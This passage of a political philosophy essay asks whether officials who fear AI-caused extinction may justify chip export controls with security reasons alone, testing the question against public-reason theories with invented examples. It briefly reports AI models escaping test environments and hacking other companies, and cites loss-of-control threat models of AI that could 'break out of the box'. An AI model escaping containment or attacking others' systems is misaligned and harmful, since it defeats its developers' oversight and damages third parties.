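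Cruz also complains in the letter that Vice President Kamala Harris defined the risks of AI as including "threats to humanity as a whole", which suggests that the administration did not keep quiet about extinction.

Cruz, the Washington Examiner and the Cairo Review essay all start from much the same grants and jobs but draw different conclusions about motive. The motive is censorship and favours for big companies according to Cruz, an investor's interests according to critics in the Examiner, and a theory about controlling AI through hardware according to the essay. A person could have several of these motives at once, but evidence that fits so many of them does little to support any one.

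### Policy in 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That December he signed another, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its opening sentence presents AI as a source of strength rather than a danger, promising that American leadership in AI will bring "national and economic security and dominance across many domains".

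The administration became more willing to intervene after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026, because officials worried that AI companies weren't restraining their most advanced systems. While the White House was considering a new order, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on television that future models that create vulnerabilities might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release. His remark comes from a press report reposted by the advocacy group Encode.

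The order that followed in June was much milder. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as voluntary national security oversight that stops short of licensing, and notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

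The choice of agency suggests that the drafters were most concerned about cyberattacks and espionage. They could also have feared losing control of AI, because someone with that fear might want the government's best computer experts to examine new models.

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. At a cybersecurity conference in August, Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said AI companies now understood that policymakers "won't just sit by and let you make a Terminator factory", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Two OpenAI engineers said at the same conference that their company was slowing its testing and adding safeguards.

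Alm's joke on a conference panel about the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, did raise the subject of extinction. But he did not say that fear of extinction had led the government to do anything. He also refused to say what tools the government could use against a reckless company. Governments often want to keep their methods secret for ordinary reasons, so we can't infer a hidden motive from his refusal.

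After the summer's incidents, an official no longer has to choose between talking about security and talking about control. When a model breaks out of a test and hacks a company, it has carried out a cyberattack and its developer has lost control of it, at least for a while. In 2022 an official might reasonably have expected people not to understand her if she talked about AI deceiving its makers. By August 2026 she could point to an example, so she had less to gain from leaving the subject out.

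The Trump administration revoked Biden's order, but it came to want some of the same things once officials saw what new models could do to computer networks. Security concerns alone can evidently lead people to such policies. This doesn't show how Biden's officials arrived at theirs, but it means there is less need to explain their policies by a secret fear of extinction.

### Stating both reasons

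Some writers on AI and national security present existential concerns together with security reasons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) name three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and other rogue actors, and AI systems that nobody controls. They want governments to track advanced chips and keep them from terrorists, much as governments guard uranium. They also argue that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, so its rivals may sabotage the project before that happens.

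Because the three men say openly what worries them, readers can judge each of their reasons separately. A reader who thinks uncontrolled AI is a fantasy can ignore that part of their case and still decide whether bioterrorism justifies tracking chips, and one who distrusts talk of an arms race can set that argument aside and weigh the others.

Mitre (2025), a vice president of RAND, presented *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. He listed a sudden "wonder weapon", a shift in the balance of power, help for amateurs who want to build weapons, instability between rivals, and AI that becomes an independent actor able to "break out of the box". He advised the government to prepare plans for a loss of control.

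These men could be frank more easily than a minister trying to pass a bill. But they show that a person can mention loss of control to a security audience without giving up the rest of the argument. They also count AI systems themselves among the threats to national security, along with armies, spies and terrorists, which makes concealment harder to identify. An official who says that a rule protects "national security" might mean any of these. Her audience can tell which ones she means if she lists them, as Biden's order did when it defined the models it covered. She is much closer to a covert justification if she leaves the phrase unexplained because she expects everyone to think of China.

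### Telling two sincere reasons from a pretext

An official can sincerely fear both a foreign army and human extinction, so proving that she feared extinction would not show that her security reason was a pretext. A pretext is a stated reason that was not one of her actual reasons for the rule. To show that security was a pretext, an investigator needs evidence of how much each fear contributed to her decision.

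Her earlier writings can show what she believed before she had a rule to defend. Her security reason would look sincere if she had warned about China's army for ten years, whatever else she feared, but convenient if she had published essays about extinction and never shown any interest in China until she needed an argument for export controls. People can check Buchanan's claim about his career in this way. General remarks are less useful. In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Matheny mentions the need to "navigate these risks and put up guardrails", which could refer to almost any risk.

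An internal draft could settle the matter if it contained a note such as "say China, because nobody will vote for extinction". A draft with a deleted paragraph about extinction would be much weaker evidence. A lawyer might have cut the paragraph because she doubted that the export control laws covered that risk, or an editor might have cut it because the document was too long.

A deletion might prove little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an investigator knows that an official feared extinction, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her security reason was a pretext. He then finds the deleted paragraph. He estimates that he would find such a deletion in 60 per cent of cases of pretext and 30 per cent of cases where the official sincerely held both reasons. Out of 100 such officials, 6 would have a pretext and a deleted paragraph (60 per cent of 10), and 27 would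 have two sincere reasons and a deleted paragraph (30 per cent of 90). The chance of a pretext is now 6 in 33, or about 18 per cent. He has cause to keep looking, but it is still much more likely that she sincerely held both reasons.

A rule's design can show whether it fits the reasons officials gave for it. The 2022 controls restrict what China can buy but not what American companies can build, so they are poorly suited to slowing AI down everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security also agreed to consider applications case by case when companies from the United States and certain other countries wanted chipmaking equipment for their own factories in China. That exception fits a concern about who controls the factory. But an official who feared extinction might also support these rules if she thought a long American lead would give developers time to make AI safe. The breadth of the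 controls doesn't distinguish her motive from Sullivan's, since both would want them to cover more than weapons.

The conditions under which an official would repeal a rule reveal more, because one of her two fears could end while the other remained. The table is based on the assumption that she acts on her beliefs.

| What changes | Rivalry alone moved her | Fear of extinction alone moved her | Either would have been enough |
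|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting peace with China, but AI is still dangerous | Repeals the rule | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Rivalry continues, but researchers show that AI will stay under control | Keeps the rule | Repeals it | Keeps it |

If someone cites rivalry as her reason for a rule, but would keep the rule after a lasting peace and drop it once AI was safe, then rivalry is a pretext. Officials could make this easier to check by stating in advance what would lead them to withdraw a rule. The Bureau said it would replace its own chip controls if an international export control group adopted some, but that condition concerns who imposes the controls, so it is no evidence of the Bureau's motive.

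Chhabra's ChinaTalk interview is better evidence. He says that the idea of staying only a couple of generations ahead became popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no great enemy, and that competition with China forced officials to reconsider it. This implies that the case for the largest possible lead would weaken if the rivalry ended, which is what we would expect him to say if the rivalry motivated him. It is still only modest evidence, because he said it three years after the rule, while working for a company that wanted to keep the controls.

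## Testing an official who fears extinction and cites security

Public records don't show everything a real official believed, so the hypothetical official with the chip rule is easier to judge. She fears that AI will end humanity, but in public she says only that a rival's army would use the chips. Whether she wrongs anyone depends on what she thinks of that security reason and on what her fear leads her to do.

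The table varies these facts one at a time. It assumes that security and her fear are the only reasons for the rule, that her fear is not a public reason, and that only one rule is being considered unless the table mentions a wider one. The motive column uses Audi's requirement with "public" in place of "secular", and the convergence column uses Billingham's conditions. The philosophers who proposed these tests were writing about judges, legislators and religious citizens, so the verdicts extend their views to AI policy, and some of these philosophers might disagree with the results.

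| What she thinks | Belief | Sufficiency | Motive | Counterfactual test | Convergence | Carey's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security justifies the rule, but extinction worries her more | Passes | Passes | Uncertain | Passes | May pass | Passes as worded |
| Security counts in favour of the rule but is not enough | Depends on what she claims | Fails | Fails | Fails | May pass | Passes only if she admits it is not enough |
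| The security claim is false | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails if others rely on the claim | Fails |
| Security justifies the rule, but favours a narrower one | Passes | Disputed | Depends on the alternatives | Fails | May pass | Disputed |
| The security claim is doubtful, and she says she is arguing from her audience's beliefs | Passes | Fails unless she adds a reason of her own | Fails | Fails | May pass | Passes if she says the reason is not enough |

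### Where the tests disagree

An official who thinks security justifies the rule deserves little criticism for citing it, even if extinction worries her more, because either reason alone would lead her to support the rule. Neblo calls such decisions over-determined. He points out that Rawls considered only these decisions when he asked whether people are hypocrites if they don't admit that their strongest reasons come from a comprehensive doctrine.

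It is uncertain whether security alone would have motivated the official. She might have acted on it even though she cares more about extinction, just as a man who moves house mainly to be near his mother might have moved for the cheaper rent alone.

She can also meet Carey's principle as *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* quotes it. But if she left out extinction to steer her listeners, she would still be manipulating them in Carey's sense.

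If she thinks the security reason is not enough, her sincerity depends on exactly what she says. She believes the statement "A rival's army would use these chips." But when a minister introduces a bill and gives only one reason for it, listeners will assume she thinks that reason is enough. She can avoid misleading them by adding that it is only part of her case.

Audi's original principles require secular reasons instead of public ones. The official's fear of extinction is secular, unless it rests on religious prophecy. She thinks it justifies the rule, and it motivates her to act, so she fails only because Audi also requires her to be willing to offer it. This result is odd because Audi wanted to stop religion from deciding laws, and her fault is withholding a secular reason.

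An official who thinks the security claim is false fails almost every sincerity test, unless she persuades herself that it is true. Schwartzman says in a footnote that sincerity probably depends on what a speaker thinks she believes. If the official repeats the claim to committees for a year and ends up thinking she believes it, she becomes sincere in his sense. She would still fail Quong's test, which requires her belief to be reasonable, because repeating a claim is not evidence for it.

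The unsettled verdicts on the wider rule, including the one on motive, depend on whether that rule is compared with no rule or with the narrow rule, as in the example with invented figures. Carey's principle is ambiguous in the same way, because applying it also means judging whether a reason is "sufficient".

Neblo suggests that a majority should choose the policy it sincerely finds "best justified among available alternatives". He compares a test that only separates acceptable from unacceptable arguments to reducing a ranking to yeses and noes, which loses information. This is a good reason to compare the wide rule with the narrow one, especially when the official has already compared them and knows which is better justified.

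An official who argues openly from her audience's beliefs says only that the rule follows from them. She can believe this while doubting that the rival will ever fight a war. But she hasn't given a reason that she herself thinks is sufficient, so she fails the sufficiency test until she does. Saying "you think war is likely" doesn't fully satisfy Carey's requirement either, because the official must also say whether she thinks the likelihood of war is a sufficient public reason.

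Existential concern may be a public reason when it is about people now alive. If it were, much of the table would change. The official would pass the counterfactual test in every row, even the one where she lies about missiles. That test applies to how she decided, so it cannot replace a test of whether she believes what she says.

### Why the convergence view helps her so little

The convergence view seems to offer the official an easy defence, because it doesn't require supporters of a rule to share a reason. She supports the rule because she fears extinction, and hawks in parliament support it because they fear a foreign army. Billingham asks only that she believe she is justified in supporting the rule, and that she not believe the rule is impossible to justify to somebody else. Even an official who thinks security is not enough to justify the rule can meet the first condition with her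 fear of extinction and the second with the hawks' worries.

But the convergence view is better suited to religious reasons than to security reasons. No satellite photograph could show that Christians are wrong to help the poor, but one could show that a supposed missile factory makes tractors. Since Billingham does not let people rely on beliefs they know to be false, the official has to separate the claims that make up her security case:

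- The rival's army is buying the chips.
- The chips will give that army an advantage within ten years.
- Preventing that advantage is worth the lost trade.

If the official knows that the army is not buying the chips, she cannot treat the rule as justified to people who support it because they believe the army is buying them. She may rely on the hawks' support if she merely cares less about military advantage than they do, because they are not making a factual mistake that she could correct.

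The ten-year forecast is harder. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the chips will give the army an advantage, and the official thinks the chance is 2 per cent. If they have all seen the same evidence, she can let the members rely on their own estimate, as long as she does not present it as hers. But if her lower figure comes from an intelligence report they have not read, she knows something that would probably change their minds.

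Billingham admits that his standard of easily obtained information is vague. He says his argument does not depend on exactly where the line falls, but this matters a great deal to an official whose best evidence is secret.

The official also faces a problem with the exporter who stands to lose customers. Billingham imagines that Charlotte interferes with Donald and justifies it by a value Donald accepts, although his other values completely outweigh it in this case. Billingham thinks she fails to respect Donald, because she picks out his reasons in favour of her interference and ignores his conclusive reasons against it. The official would do the same if she told the exporter that he too cares about national defence, knowing that he would still prefer no rule, all things considered.

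Billingham says there might also be a duty not to support a law that one knows cannot be publicly justified, if one's support makes it likely to pass. A minister's support usually does affect whether a law passes.

The convergence view is more lenient about the wide rule, because Billingham compares a law with having no law on the subject. People who would have preferred the narrow rule may still have sufficient reason to accept the wide one. But they can only judge whether it is better than having no rule if they know roughly how officials will use it.

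### What citizens lose even when security is enough

Suppose security does justify the rule, and the official would have chosen the same rule on security grounds alone. Then her silence about extinction makes no difference to whether parliament should pass it today. But unlike a judge, who has usually finished with a case after giving one good reason, the official will have to administer the rule for years, and her fear of extinction may guide how she does it.

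Suppose the rule covers chips above a certain speed, and parliament lets her ministry change the list of covered chips. A year later, a manufacturer introduces a slower, cheaper chip. It is of little use in weapons, but a company could connect thousands of these chips to train a powerful AI model. If she were concerned only with security, she would leave the chip off the list, but she adds it because she fears extinction. She tells parliament, truthfully, that a foreign army might find some use for it.

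Parliament never debated whether the ministry should restrict chips to slow down AI, so it set no limit on how far the official could go for that purpose. Members who think the risk of extinction is negligible had no chance to ask for a limit, while those who share her fear might have wanted to go further, for instance by restricting what domestic companies may build.

She has similar discretion over enforcement. She has a fixed number of inspectors and can send them to arms dealers or to civilian data centres. She also decides whether to recommend renewing the rule when it expires. A company deciding whether to build a factory for slower chips will read her speeches to guess what she might restrict next. It could lose a lot of money by relying on them, even though everything in them is true.

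Her defenders could reply that each later decision needs its own justification, so she does no harm until she makes one that security cannot justify. This is right in principle, but few people have the time to check hundreds of licensing decisions, and those who do will check them against the reasons she gave publicly. According to Schwartzman, citizens need an opportunity to understand and evaluate the grounds of a legal decision, whether or not they agree with those grounds. They have no such opportunity if she applies the rule on grounds she has kept from them.

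The official could avoid most of this problem by asking parliament to write the security purpose into the rule and keeping to that purpose. If she objects that this would stop her from adding the slower chip, security was not enough to justify the rule she really wanted.

### When the rivalry ends

The official would be in a harder position if relations with the rival improved. Suppose parliament passed the rule for five years, by 55 votes to 45. Forty of the supporters care only about the rival's army. The other 15 also fear extinction, and that fear would be enough for them to support the rule.

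In the fourth year, the two countries sign a peace treaty, and inspectors confirm that the rival has dismantled the weapons that worried parliament. Security no longer justifies the rule, but the official still wants to renew it.

She has never said anything false, and her beliefs about AI haven't changed. But if she gives her old speech again, she will be offering a reason she now thinks is false or insufficient. Because the world has changed, she has gone from passing most of the tests in the table to failing most of them.

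She could let the rule expire, as her speeches implied she would. This would be fair to the 40 members who voted for it on security grounds, but she believes it would leave everyone in danger.

She could instead cite another security reason, such as terrorism. She may sincerely believe that terrorists want the chips. But the rule was designed for an army that buys chips by the hundred thousand, and a terrorist group could probably stay below its limits. If she wants to keep the rule unchanged, terrorism is a pretext, because an official who really wanted to stop terrorists would redraft it.

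To save the rule honestly, she has to tell parliament about her fear, but she has left it late. She begins with 15 of the 51 votes she needs. The other 40 members may feel that she tricked them, because they could have tied the rule's expiry to a treaty if they had known she would want to keep it after one. Critics could have spent four years looking for mistakes in her argument about AI, but they will only now begin to examine it.

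She might reply that the rule would have failed if she had been open from the start. If 6 of the 40 had found talk of extinction absurd and withdrawn their support, the rule would have lost by 49 votes to 51. This is a serious reply, because she thought security alone was enough to justify the rule. Because they disliked her other reason, the six would have rejected a rule they had good reason to support.

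But the treaty also gives her a chance to persuade the former rival to restrict AI, which she should want if AI could kill everyone. Her silence makes this harder, because that country's negotiators have heard for four years that the controls were meant to weaken their army. They have little reason to believe her if she now says that she was also trying to protect their citizens.

### Whether the stakes excuse her

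The best defence of concealment is that the duty to be sincere matters less than human survival. Suppose the bill would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 if it passed. With roughly 8 billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average. If mentioning extinction made the bill 20 percentage points less likely to pass, being open would lead to 160,000 more deaths on average. It seems perverse to accept that many deaths so that parliament can hear the official's full reasons.

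Many moral philosophers would take this argument seriously. In her introduction to Baiasu and Loriaux's book, Loriaux explains that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, may permit or even require a lie that would save many innocent people. Even Schwartzman, who does not base the duty of sincerity only on good results, allows judges a very narrow exception in extraordinary cases.

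Kant famously held that you must not lie, however much harm the truth would do. Loriaux retells Kant's example, in which a murderer at your door asks whether your friend is inside and you cannot avoid answering yes or no. Few people agree with Kant about the murderer, but not all of their reasons for disagreeing would justify what the official does. The murderer has no right to your help, whereas the official is using power that belongs to the citizens she hides her reasons from. She can also usually avoid the subject of extinction without lying.

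According to Loriaux, Kant singled out lies that take from people what is rightfully theirs, such as a seller's lies in a fraudulent contract. Even someone who finds Kant too strict about lying to a murderer may agree with him about these. An official who makes an exporter lose his customers by inventing a missile programme does something similar. High stakes might excuse leaving out a fear of extinction but not inventing a threat, and they certainly don't excuse the invention if leaving out the fear would have been enough.

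The calculation of lives saved also assumes the official is right that the rule would reduce the danger. Chip controls might increase it, for instance by driving the rival to develop AI in secret with fewer precautions. The rule could then raise the chance of extinction by, say, 1 in 10,000 instead of lowering it.

Suppose also that the bill is certain to pass if she hides her fear. If she discloses it, a helpful rule has an 80 per cent chance of passing. A harmful one has only a 40 per cent chance, because open debate exposes half of the harmful rules that would otherwise pass. All these figures are invented.

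| Chance that the rule lowers the risk | Expected lives saved if she hides her fear | Expected lives saved if she discloses it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 160,000 | 256,000 |
| 75 per cent | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 90 per cent | 640,000 | 544,000 |

In the 60 per cent case, hiding her fear saves 0.6 × 800,000 − 0.4 × 800,000 = 160,000 lives on average. Disclosing it saves 0.6 × 0.8 × 800,000 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 800,000 = 256,000. Hiding it saves more lives only if she is right to be more than 75 per cent sure that the rule lowers the risk.

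That threshold is the same however much is at stake. If the rule changed the chance of extinction by ten times as much, every count of lives in the table would be ten times larger and the threshold would still be 75 per cent. Higher stakes make it more important to choose correctly between hiding the fear and disclosing it, but which choice is better still depends on how likely she is to be wrong and how good other people are at noticing.

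An official who wants to conceal her fear will probably say that she is 90 per cent sure. But people are often overconfident, and she has kept her argument from critics who might have shown her that she is too. She could consult experts privately, which would be better than consulting nobody, but she would choose them herself.

She could also reply that public debate about extinction is too poor to expose mistakes. If ridicule defeats good rules as often as bad ones, disclosure loses lives without correcting anything, and in this calculation concealment is the better choice whenever the rule is more likely to help than to harm. The argument from extreme stakes depends on this claim about public debate. Someone who thinks that debate never corrects officials' mistakes will find the argument convincing, but that belief also removes one of the main reasons for wanting public debate.

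Other people can use the same excuse for concealment. Suppose a second official believes that slowing down AI will delay cures and that millions of people will die as a result. She opposes the chip rule but talks only about jobs. Each official thinks the stakes justify hiding the real reason, so parliament debates missiles and jobs without discussing whether advanced AI is likely to kill more people than it saves.

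Religious officials can claim even higher stakes. A follower of Calvin may believe that heresy leads to eternal damnation. If the size of a feared harm excused concealment, the people with the best excuse would be those whose doctrines public reason is supposed to keep out of the law.

The official can reply that others can check the evidence for her fear. This distinguishes her from Calvin, but it also weakens her excuse, because she could offer them a fear they can check as a public reason. Her only remaining excuse is that they would judge it badly. She may be right, but the official who fears for the cures will say the same about her own listeners.

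The excuse also becomes more harmful as more people use it. Loriaux notes that even consequentialists have to count the damage to society when untruthfulness becomes common. In another passage Schwartzman quotes, David Shapiro suspects that his own defence of judicial candour amounts to a kind of rule-utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules that have the best results overall. On that view, harms too small to see in a single case still matter because they add up.

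Some of the damage would fall on the official's own cause. If a leaked memo shows that her speeches about missiles were a cover for something else, people will be more suspicious the next time she warns them about AI. And if her security argument convinces people that the rival must not get ahead, they may demand faster AI development at home, which is what she fears.

The argument from extreme stakes is strongest in an emergency. If the official has a few hours to stop something terrible, she may have no time to explain her reasons, and she can tell parliament everything the following week. The argument is much weaker for a chip rule that parliament debates for months and officials then enforce for years.

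### Whether silence can be respectful

Someone could object that the official would do wrong by voicing her fear, not by keeping quiet. If her fear depends on the moral value of people who may never be born, she might think that raising it in a debate about chips would be disrespectful.

Religious people face this difficulty when liberals ask them to argue in secular terms and then suspect them of not meaning what they say. *The Case for Insincerity* (2003) asks whether they may offer secular justifications that they don't sincerely accept as consistent with their religion, and notes that some religious writers and prominent liberals disdain the idea. If existential concern is not a public reason, the official is in much the same position, because critics can accuse her of imposing her doctrine if she mentions that concern and of hiding it if she doesn't.

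The official's silence about her fear is respectful only if she keeps the fear from deciding which rule she chooses. Neblo writes in his draft that public reason will leave people's basic moral premises "either completely impotent or completely redundant" on all the important questions. The official's fear is redundant if security alone would lead her to the same rule. Leaving it out can then show respect, as he thinks it does in over-determined cases, where more than one reason is sufficient. If security favours a narrower rule, she has to choose that rule, which makes her fear impotent. If she chooses the wider rule and doesn't mention her fear, she imposes a contested belief on her fellow citizens without giving them a chance to challenge it.

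She can also mention her fear without asking anybody to accept it. She might say, "I also worry that advanced AI could kill us all, but I am not asking you to support the rule for that reason, and I would support it without that worry." People who think the worry is foolish can then judge the security case separately, and if her ministry starts adding slower chips to the list, they know to check whether that worry is the reason. An official who chose the wide rule because she fears extinction could not honestly say she would support it without that fear.
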